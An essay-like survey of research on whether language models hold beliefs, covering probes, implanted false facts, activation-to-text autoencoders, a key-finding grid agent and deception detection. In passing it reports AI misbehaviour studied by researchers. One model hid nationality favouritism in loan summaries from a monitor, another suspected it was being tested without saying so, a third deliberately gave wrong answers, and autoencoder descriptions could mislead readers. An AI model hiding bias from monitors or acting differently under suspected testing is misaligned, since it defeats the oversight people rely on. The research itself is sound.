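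A model also has to represent claims that it doesn't accept. If a text says that Anna believes a cup is blue when it is really red, a capable model answers "blue" when asked what Anna believes and "red" when asked about the cup. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief–Reality Separation Lives in Routing over a Shared Value Slot*, found that the models they studied carry the colour in the same part of their activations, or "slot", in both cases. They located the slot using questions about belief. When they swapped its contents during questions about reality, the answer moved 87 to 95% of the way to the other colour, depending on the model. A separate mechanism selects whether the question is about Anna's belief or the real cup. Swapping that part between the two kinds of question had an effect of at most 16%.

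Someone who finds the token "blue" in the slot can't tell from that alone whether the model believes the cup is blue. We would expect this on Fodor's theory, in which a belief and a desire can share the same inner sentence. To find beliefs in a language model, we therefore have to identify what uses a token as well as the token itself.

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* describes an example of such a user. Suppose that in a story Ana fills a bottle with milk and Ben fills a cup with coffee. The model labels each character, object and drink as the first or second of its kind, and stores the labels for Ana and the bottle together with "milk". When a question asks what Ana thinks is in the bottle, the model attaches copies of those labels to the end of the question. Attention heads use the copies to look back and fetch the matching drink, rather like finding a cell in a table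 by its row and column. If the story adds that Ana can see Ben, the model uses another label to fetch information about what he did, and updates its representation of her beliefs.

### Facts that researchers put there

Another way to study a model's beliefs is to give it new ones. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Stewart Slocum and colleagues implanted false facts in language models and measured how deeply the models held them. They tested whether an implanted fact affected answers to questions several reasoning steps away from it. They also challenged the models directly, told them to examine their own answers critically, and used linear probes to compare the activations for implanted facts with those for facts the models had learned in the usual way.

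Stating the false fact in the prompt didn't implant it deeply, and neither did editing the weights directly, as in the edit that changed the Eiffel Tower's location. The most successful method was to have an AI write many documents as if the false fact were true, and then train the model on them. The model often then treated the fact much like its ordinary knowledge, even when challenged. But false facts that contradicted basic knowledge about the world were less robust, and the probes could distinguish them from genuine knowledge.

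The edit to the Eiffel Tower changed what the model wrote about the tower, but it may therefore not have been like changing a single entry in a table. If a model places the tower in Rome but still relies on its being in Paris when asked less directly, it is like a robot that says the beer is gone and keeps offering to fetch one. Training on documents seems to avoid this inconsistency by changing many associations together, so whatever makes the model hold the fact may well be spread widely over its weights.

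The fact that Paris is in France is much better connected than any of these. It appears in a great many training documents, on subjects such as trains, elections, wine and the Second World War. A model will generally use it to answer questions that don't mention it, and stick to it when a user insists that Paris is in Belgium. We asked of Cynthia that many of her dispositions depend on a common source and change together, and the model does well by the same standard. A representationalist who doesn't demand a separate stored sentence has good reason to say that the model believes Paris is in France. Whether the model's behaviour would have been enough to settle the matter, without internal evidence, is a separate question.

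### Turning activations into text

Probes can only find what researchers think to look for, so discovering an unexpected belief requires a method that doesn't start from a list of candidates. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved "lens" for reading the concepts that a model represents in its middle layers. For instance, a model asked for the capital of the country where the Louvre stands might represent France before it answers. But a list of concepts again doesn't show what the model takes to be true of them.

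Researchers at the AI company Anthropic went further and trained language models to describe activations in whole paragraphs. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, an introduction for the public, compares activations to brain activity and says that they encode the thoughts of its model Claude. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One copy of the model receives a list of activations and writes a description. A second copy reconstructs the activations from the description alone. The researchers train both copies to make the reconstruction as close as possible to the original.

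They measure success as the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures. A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 means it is perfect. Their systems reached 0.6 to 0.8. This measure doesn't reward the description for being true, or even readable. To make it readable, they first trained both copies on summaries of texts that Claude had written.

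Some of the descriptions clearly capture something the model uses. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers changed "rabbit" and related words in the description to fit "mouse" instead, turned the edited text back into activations, and used the difference to steer the model. The second line changed as they intended in about half of the attempts.

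The edit may simply have made the word "mouse" more likely. Another test avoids this problem. The researchers asked Claude for an odd number, while a line in its instructions indicated that it would receive a reward for even ones. It nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They then edited the description of its activations at the end of that line, changing "reward" to "penalty". Claude gave odd numbers much more often, although the edit contained no numbers. Changing a premise seems to have changed the conclusion.

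In a third case, the researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer is 491. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before the tool replied and later returned to it. The researchers checked this with a different method, which traces the influence of one part of the network on another. They found two competing tokens, one for each number. The final answer depended on both, but more strongly on the one for the number Claude had calculated.

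But the descriptions also contain many false claims. Some are easy to spot because they concern the text the model was reading. For example, one description of a passage about Korean historical records named a source that the passage never mentioned. Claims about the general theme are right more often than claims about details. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that, for Claude Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about themes were accurate, compared with 28% of claims about particular people or things and 24% of claims about details. A claim is also more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions for several neighbouring words.

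The same article reports a more worrying experiment on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers repeated the training but started with summaries that Claude had deliberately filled with falsehoods. The resulting system reconstructed activations almost as well as the normal one, scoring 0.68 against 0.70, but 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Even in the normal system, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during the final stage of training. Training did remove some nonsense. When the researchers added a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage to every summary, it soon disappeared from the descriptions, presumably because it took up space and didn't help the reconstruction.

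The researchers suggest that a few correct details, especially the last word of the text, may be enough to rebuild most of the activations. The false claims might also work as a kind of code, if they vary with the text in a way that the second copy can learn. Either way, the second copy can use sentences that mislead a human reader to rebuild the activations. The small model's results show that a good reconstruction doesn't prove that the description is true, though they may not carry over to larger models, whose descriptions are more accurate.

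This matters most when there is nothing to compare the description with. In one safety test, Claude Opus 4.6 had the opportunity to blackmail an engineer and didn't take it. It never mentioned in its written reasoning that the scenario might be a test, but the descriptions of its activations suggested that it suspected so. The researchers couldn't check this directly, so they made such scenarios more realistic. Signs of suspicion in the descriptions became less frequent, as expected if the descriptions reflected something real. That supports the method in general, though any single description could still be wrong.

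Anthropic's interpretability team nevertheless now relies on such methods. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says the team used to aim mainly to explain fully how neural networks work, but has turned to research that could help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only what a model writes may miss more of what leads to its actions. Anthropic already uses monitors based on translating activations into text, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be its main safeguard.

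## A language model agent that must find a key

An agent is a language model inside a program that lets it act, so it has to choose what to do next as well as write answers. Researchers can then compare what its activations represent, what it reports and what it does. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison in a puzzle so small that the researchers always knew the best move.

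The agent was gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small open model from OpenAI. It had to cross a nine-by-nine grid with 39 cells it could enter and walls everywhere else. A locked door stood between it and the goal, so it first had to fetch a key. At each step, the agent received the whole map as text and was told whether it was carrying the key, but it had no record of its earlier moves. It reasoned in writing and then chose left, right, up or down. It made 3,194 decisions in 200 attempts.

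### The belief-action gap

The researchers trained probes to read the agent's position from its activations, along with whether it had the key and whether the door was open. Together these gave a probability for each of the 142 situations the agent could be in. To estimate what the agent wanted, they worked backwards from its moves to the preferences that would best explain them, and so gave each situation a value. They then calculated what they call the belief-action gap:

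*R* = max E[*g*(*a*′)] − E[*g*(*a*)]

Here *a* is the move the agent made, and *g*(*a*) is the value of the situation that move leads to. E is an average over the situations the agent might be in, weighted by the probes' probabilities. The first term uses the move *a*′ with the highest average.

Suppose the probes give a probability of 0.8 that the key is just to the agent's right and 0.2 that it is just to its left. If reaching the key is worth 1 and any other outcome is worth 0, moving right has an average value of 0.8 and moving left 0.2. The gap between the best move and the agent's move is therefore 0.6 if it moves left and 0 if it moves right. The gap for moving right is 0 even if the key is on the left, since the agent would then have acted sensibly on a false belief.

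The researchers measured everything twice, once when they made the agent choose immediately and once after it had reasoned. They tested the probes on situations that weren't in the probes' training data:

| Measure | Choosing immediately | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Probe is right about the key | 100% | 89.5% |
| Probe finds the exact position | 34.8% | 13.1% |
| Probe is at most one cell off | 95.5% | 60.8% |
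| Average belief-action gap | 0.316 | 0.199 |

After reasoning, the agent's moves agreed better with its estimated beliefs, although those beliefs had become harder to read from its activations. So a more precise idea of where it was doesn't seem to explain its better choices. But the probes read only the activations for the last three pieces of text in the reasoning, and the model could still look back at the map, so it may not have needed to store its position in those activations.

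The gap also calls for caution, because some of what looks like a failure to act on a belief may just mean that the researchers misjudged the agent's preferences. The preferences they inferred predicted only 29.2% of its moves in new situations when it chose immediately, hardly better than guessing among four moves, and 45.2% when it reasoned first.

### Walking into a wall

In separate runs, the researchers asked the model questions about the same maps, such as whether the cell on its left was a wall. In 15 situations, it answered correctly about every direction, while the probes were right 73 to 100% of the time, depending on the direction. In three cases they examined closely, the agent had tried to walk into a wall, but when asked about that direction, it correctly said the way was blocked.

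A representationalist would ask whether the agent had a token for the wall while it was choosing. If it did, it may have believed that the way was blocked and failed to use that belief, like the man who drove towards the closed bridge. If it didn't, the question may have led it to work out something it had overlooked. We can't tell from the reports which happened, because they come from separate runs.

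A dispositionalist who counts both speech and action would say that the agent only partly fit the pattern of believing there was a wall. An interpretationist can treat a rare collision as a slip, as long as we can still predict most of the agent's moves by assuming that it knows the map. If it kept walking into walls that it correctly reported, this interpretation would fail, and there might be no fact about what it believed.

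Sometimes a probe's result conflicts with both the agent's reports and its moves. The most likely explanation is a bad probe, as with the early linear probes for Othello. A representationalist who trusted the probe anyway would have to say the agent had a belief that affected nothing it said or did.

The researchers also interrupted the agent's reasoning at many points and made it choose a move. Its preferred move changed six times on average before it settled, typically about halfway through the reasoning. Only 14 of the 682 changes coincided with an answer about the neighbouring walls, the key or the door switching between right and wrong. But none of these questions was about the route, so the agent could have changed its mind about which way was shorter without changing any of its answers.

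The agent's written reasoning strongly influenced its choice of move. When the researchers combined the description of one situation with the start of the reasoning from another, the agent gave a probability of 60 to 67% to the move that went with the reasoning, and only 13 to 17% to the move it had originally made in the situation described. Pushing its activations towards a particular move worked in 3.6% of cases, no more often than a random push of the same size. Other edits to the activations might work better. The written reasoning is a token that the agent uses, somewhat too readily, since it followed reasoning about another situation while the correct map was still in its prompt.

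### Sixteen questions about one thing

Stronger models may be more consistent. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three areas. The models had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result. For each case, the researchers asked 16 questions in separate prompts. Some called for a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to test the patient.

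They wanted to know whether one number *z*, interpreted as the model's degree of belief, could account for all 16 answers. For a yes-or-no decision they assumed that

logit Pr(yes) = *α* + *β* logit(*z*)

where logit(*p*) is the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). The numbers *α* and *β* describe how a particular question turns the belief into a decision, and *β* is positive, so a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. The researchers estimated *z* from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others.

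For the most capable models, these predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable. Using two numbers instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions. When the best models were asked just once for a probability, their answer predicted the other answers more than 90% as well as *z* did.

Some questions posed the same decision in different ways. Suppose a bet gains 2 points if a patient has the disease and loses 1 point if not. If the probability of disease is *p*, the average gain is 2*p* − (1 − *p*), which is positive when *p* is above 1/3. A model should therefore make the same decision whether it is offered this bet, told to say yes above 33%, or told that missing a case is twice as bad as a false alarm. Weaker models often took the bet only at a higher probability, which might be ordinary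 caution about losing. The strongest models showed almost no such difference.

This is the sort of evidence an interpretationist asks for, especially since the predictions for the best models also held in new areas and when the decision was posed in new ways. Smolin and Wilder concede that a sceptic could accept all of it and still deny that the models have beliefs. A representationalist has a more specific reason to hesitate, which is that a model could work out each of the 16 answers separately from the same patient's records. If it did this well, the answers would agree without any shared token for how likely the disease is.

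### How firmly a model holds an answer

One way to look for a shared source is to give a model new evidence. For example, two observers might start by considering every possible bias of a coin equally likely. If one then sees one head in two tosses and the other sees 20 heads in 40, both should expect heads with a probability of 0.5. After one more head, the first should raise that probability to 0.6 and the second only to about 0.51. These probabilities come from the standard formula (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2), where *k* is the number of heads in *n* tosses.

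Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, distinguish a belief's content, which is the current prediction, from its weight, which is the number of new observations it is worth. They showed nine open models either a list of 64 coin tosses or a summary of the totals, followed by new tosses. Both forms contain the same evidence about the coin, so each should have a weight of 64. The lists had weights of 20 to 53 and the summaries 9 to 151, depending on the model and the question. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest.

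Suppose a model has seen 32 heads in 64 tosses and then sees 12 heads in 16. It should raise its estimate from 0.5 to about 0.55. If it gives the earlier tosses the weight of only 20, it will raise its estimate to about 0.61. Its first estimate would be 0.5 in either case, so checking only that estimate would not reveal the error.

Li and colleagues propose that these models hold an answer without the evidence behind it, and recover the weight of that evidence each time by rereading the text. When three of the models reasoned first and wrote down the counts, they gave the 64 tosses a weight of 58 to 67, whether the tosses appeared as a list or a summary. They followed the written total even when they had miscounted. Among the strongest proprietary models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms a weight near 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight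 of the list.

The researchers also wrote an answer into the activations of two small models. The answer remained after a neutral passage about a town library, but sixteen new tosses removed at least three-quarters of it. They removed a little over half of an answer that the models had reached from a real list. So even when editing a model's activations changes its answer, the model may not hold the new answer as it would hold a belief based on evidence.

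A single degree of belief can therefore predict many of a model's present answers without predicting how it will revise them. For a dispositionalist, two models that give the same estimate but respond differently to the next toss don't believe quite the same thing. Cummins required that evidence be able to count for or against a belief. The evidence does count here, but its weight depends on whether it is written as a list or a total.

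### Agents that keep notes

Many agents save text and read it again later. In 2023 Joon Sung Park and colleagues built Smallville, a simulated village whose residents were such agents. A program recorded each agent's observations in a file as English sentences. The language model rated the sentences' importance, selected those relevant to the agent's current situation, drew general conclusions from them and planned the agent's day. One agent's file began with the goal of organising a Valentine's Day party. The agent met all the other residents, invited them, asked what they would like to do and used their suggestions.

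Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, argue that a sentence in such a file is the best candidate for the agent's belief, and that it comes with suitable dispositions to speak, reason and act. An interpretationist can point out that the goal of holding a party unifies a day of conversations that otherwise have little in common. Fodor's theory requires states that have content, cause behaviour and roughly obey the generalisations of common-sense psychology. The sentences seem to qualify, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini write of the agents that "their language of thought is English".

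The file literally meets the requirement of a token and a user. An entry saying that Maria is coming to the party is much like Ana's note on the fridge, and the language model reads it as Ben read the note. But Ben didn't have to believe the note. If a prankster had written "no milk" and Ben had seen a full carton that morning, he would have ignored it. Similarly, if someone edits the file to say that the party will be on the moon, the model might treat the entry as an error and keep inviting people to the café. The file would still contain the entry and the model would still read it, but the agent wouldn't believe it.

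The mind already treats any inner sentence in Fodor's belief box as true, but an entry in a file has that status only if the agent relies on it. One could test this by changing the entry about Maria and checking whether the agent's invitations, shopping and conversation all change to match. An entry that the program never selects would fail this test.

If an entry passes, it seems fair to call it the token of a belief. It is also much easier to find than anything in Cynthia's brain. The belief then belongs to the whole agent, including the file, because the language model alone would lose it if someone deleted the file. The file contains only a small part of what the agent believes. No entry needs to state that Valentine's Day is in February or that guests can't come to a party they haven't heard about, because the model supplies that knowledge.

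Notes can also change how an agent learns. A program may save space by replacing a long record with a summary. The experiments with coins suggest that the agent will then revise its view too easily or not easily enough. Li and colleagues warn that no fixed correction would help, because the agent can err in either direction.

### Goldstein and Levinstein's verdict

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models have robust internal representations, but leave open whether they have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires also require. They see coding agents as striking evidence that they do, since these agents break a task into parts, test their work and try again when a plan fails. Their reasons for doubt are that the user sets the agent's goals, that the influences of training, general instructions and the user's requests on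 its behaviour may conflict, and that current agents start each session with no memory of earlier ones. The last reason doesn't apply to an agent with a file of notes.

In their view, the most serious threat is that a small change of wording can make a model behave very differently. One possible reply is that each conversation produces a separate agent. An instance playing chess wants to win and has no interest in the poem another instance is writing.

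Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, then asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Answers given after one piece still helped predict answers given after another, though usually less well. So instances of a model seem to share many beliefs but can differ on matters they have reasoned about, as two people with the same education might.

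Goldstein and Levinstein also suggest that a model might have a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and say things it doesn't believe to achieve it. Unstable answers would then be evidence of lying. This is possible, but without an independent way to find out what the model believes, the same explanation could be given for almost any inconsistency. Goldstein and Levinstein expect representationalists to make faster progress than interpretationists, because researchers have complete access to a model's internal workings.

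### Looking inside is not enough

Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that findings about a model's activations are too fragile to identify beliefs unless researchers also study its behaviour in many settings. Their main example is the difference between belief and acceptance. A barrister may accept, for the purposes of a trial, that a client is innocent and plan everything around that without believing it. An agent's activations might likewise mark "the door is locked" as true because the agent believes it, or because it is assuming so for the task. A probe that separates true statements from false ones could give the same reading in both cases.

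A belief should respond to evidence and stay much the same when only the stakes change, whereas people accept or stop accepting things for practical reasons. Friedman and Duede therefore want researchers to vary a model's instructions, the wording of requests, the tools it can use and the conversation so far.

They borrow a parallel from neuroscience. Weakly electric fish find objects in the dark by sensing distortions in their own electric fields. Scientists had studied the fish's responses with signals that covered the whole body. They discovered only by watching the fish hunt that such signals were mainly communication between fish, and that prey produced much narrower ones. When they applied narrow signals, they found a filtering mechanism in the nervous system that they would otherwise have missed.

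The argument is convincing against relying on a single probe in a single setting. It is weaker against experiments that change a model's activations and then observe what it does, such as the umbrella experiment, because these already include behaviour. Researchers can also run a probe while varying the stakes. Varying the setting is also problematic, because a new prompt may change what the model believes or give it a role to play.

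### Playing a part

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes a prompt from MASK, a test of honesty, that cast Gemini 2.5 Pro as a secret service agent guarding documents under the White House. In the scenario, there had been an incident that nobody else knew about. When the president asked whether the documents were secure, Gemini described itself snapping to attention and gave its word that they were. MASK would label this answer dishonest. But the answer reads like a scene from a novel, and an author who writes false dialogue isn't trying to deceive anyone. After prompts of this kind, Gemini almost always dropped its character when the researchers told it to stop role-playing.

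They also told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and this time it was very hard to get Gemini to admit its real identity. When the prompt made the pretence obvious, for instance by telling Gemini to "pretend" to be Qwen, it didn't hold on to the false identity in the same way. Smith and colleagues conclude that the original prompt had probably changed what Gemini believed about itself. If so, Gemini was sincerely mistaken when it claimed to be Qwen.

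A further question was enough to separate these two cases by behaviour. Behaviour would be less useful with a determined liar, who would also keep insisting on being Qwen. If researchers found that the model still represented itself as Gemini, and that this affected other things it did, they would have a reason to think it was lying. So Friedman and Duede's argument also works in reverse, because behaviour can leave open questions that only internal evidence could answer.

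Some people think that language models only role-play. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (Shevlin, 2026) compares this view with two others. On the "mindless machines" view, language models have no mental states, and it is wrong to describe them as if they did. Its defenders often say that a model merely predicts the next word. Shevlin replies that a complex system can have correct explanations at several levels. For example, explaining how nerve cells in the skin respond to cold doesn't show that nobody ever thinks a room is too cold.

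On the "mere roleplayers" view, talk of a model's beliefs is useful but not literally true, like talk of the beliefs of a character in a novel. This is a sensible way to treat some of what models write, such as when an agent running a small vending business in Anthropic's offices announced that it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. But a character on stage behaves coherently because the actor playing the part has real beliefs and intentions. Shevlin asks what could make a model's behavior coherent if the model has no beliefs at all. Coherence doesn't always need an author, as in the Surrealist game where each player adds to a drawing after seeing only a piece of it. Shevlin thinks the game is a better comparison for earlier models than for today's agents, which take in new information, pursue goals and cooperate.

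He therefore takes seriously a third view, that models are "minimal cognitive agents" with beliefs, desires and intentions but perhaps few other mental states. He considers belief a "shallow" concept, which depends mainly on what a system does, while a "deep" concept such as nausea also depends on the mechanism. Fodor would reject this classification. But Shevlin also suggests that belief comes in degrees along several dimensions, such as how far a state responds to evidence and how widely the system uses it in reasoning. Representationalists could accept much of that, and the weight that Li and colleagues measured is one way to quantify such a dimension.

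### When is a false statement a lie?

Whether models have beliefs matters in practice because developers want to detect when a model is deceiving them. A person who says something false without knowing it isn't lying, and the same should go for a model. To test a deception detector, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith and colleagues argue that these labels depend on claims about beliefs and goals that nobody yet knows how to check reliably.

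Even behaviour that reliably misleads people may not be a lie. A stick insect fools predators with the shape of its body. A dog may whine at the door as if it needs the toilet and then play in the garden, because whining has worked before. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that other researchers had trained to summarise loan applications. Training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning them. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically, which the monitor did not detect. The model may have been hiding its favouritism on purpose, or training may only have given it a habit of writing harsher summaries for some applicants.

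In another case, a user told the model Gemma 3 that a correct answer would help them build a weapon and that it must reply with a single letter. Gemma often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so deliberately. The explanation makes deception unlikely, though a careless evaluator might still label the behavior that way.

Researchers could try to detect statements that the model knows are false instead of deceptive intent, but they would still have to show that the model knows this. They could label examples by looking for plans to deceive in a model's written reasoning, but a detector tested only on these examples might miss deception that the model doesn't write down. A model might also mislead people in many situations without any single internal state that means "deceive", just as the chess program brought its queen out early without any token for that policy.

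Agents provide more evidence than chatbots because their actions can contradict what they say. But one contradiction isn't enough to show that an agent is lying. The agent in the grid walked into walls it correctly reported, and nobody would call those reports lies. Suppose instead that an agent tells a user the door is open, then goes to fetch the key, but leaves the key alone whenever the door really is open. An evaluator would have good reason to say that the agent believed the door was locked. To call its statement a lie, the evaluator would also need evidence that the agent was trying to mislead the user, for example that it stopped making the claim when the user could see the door.
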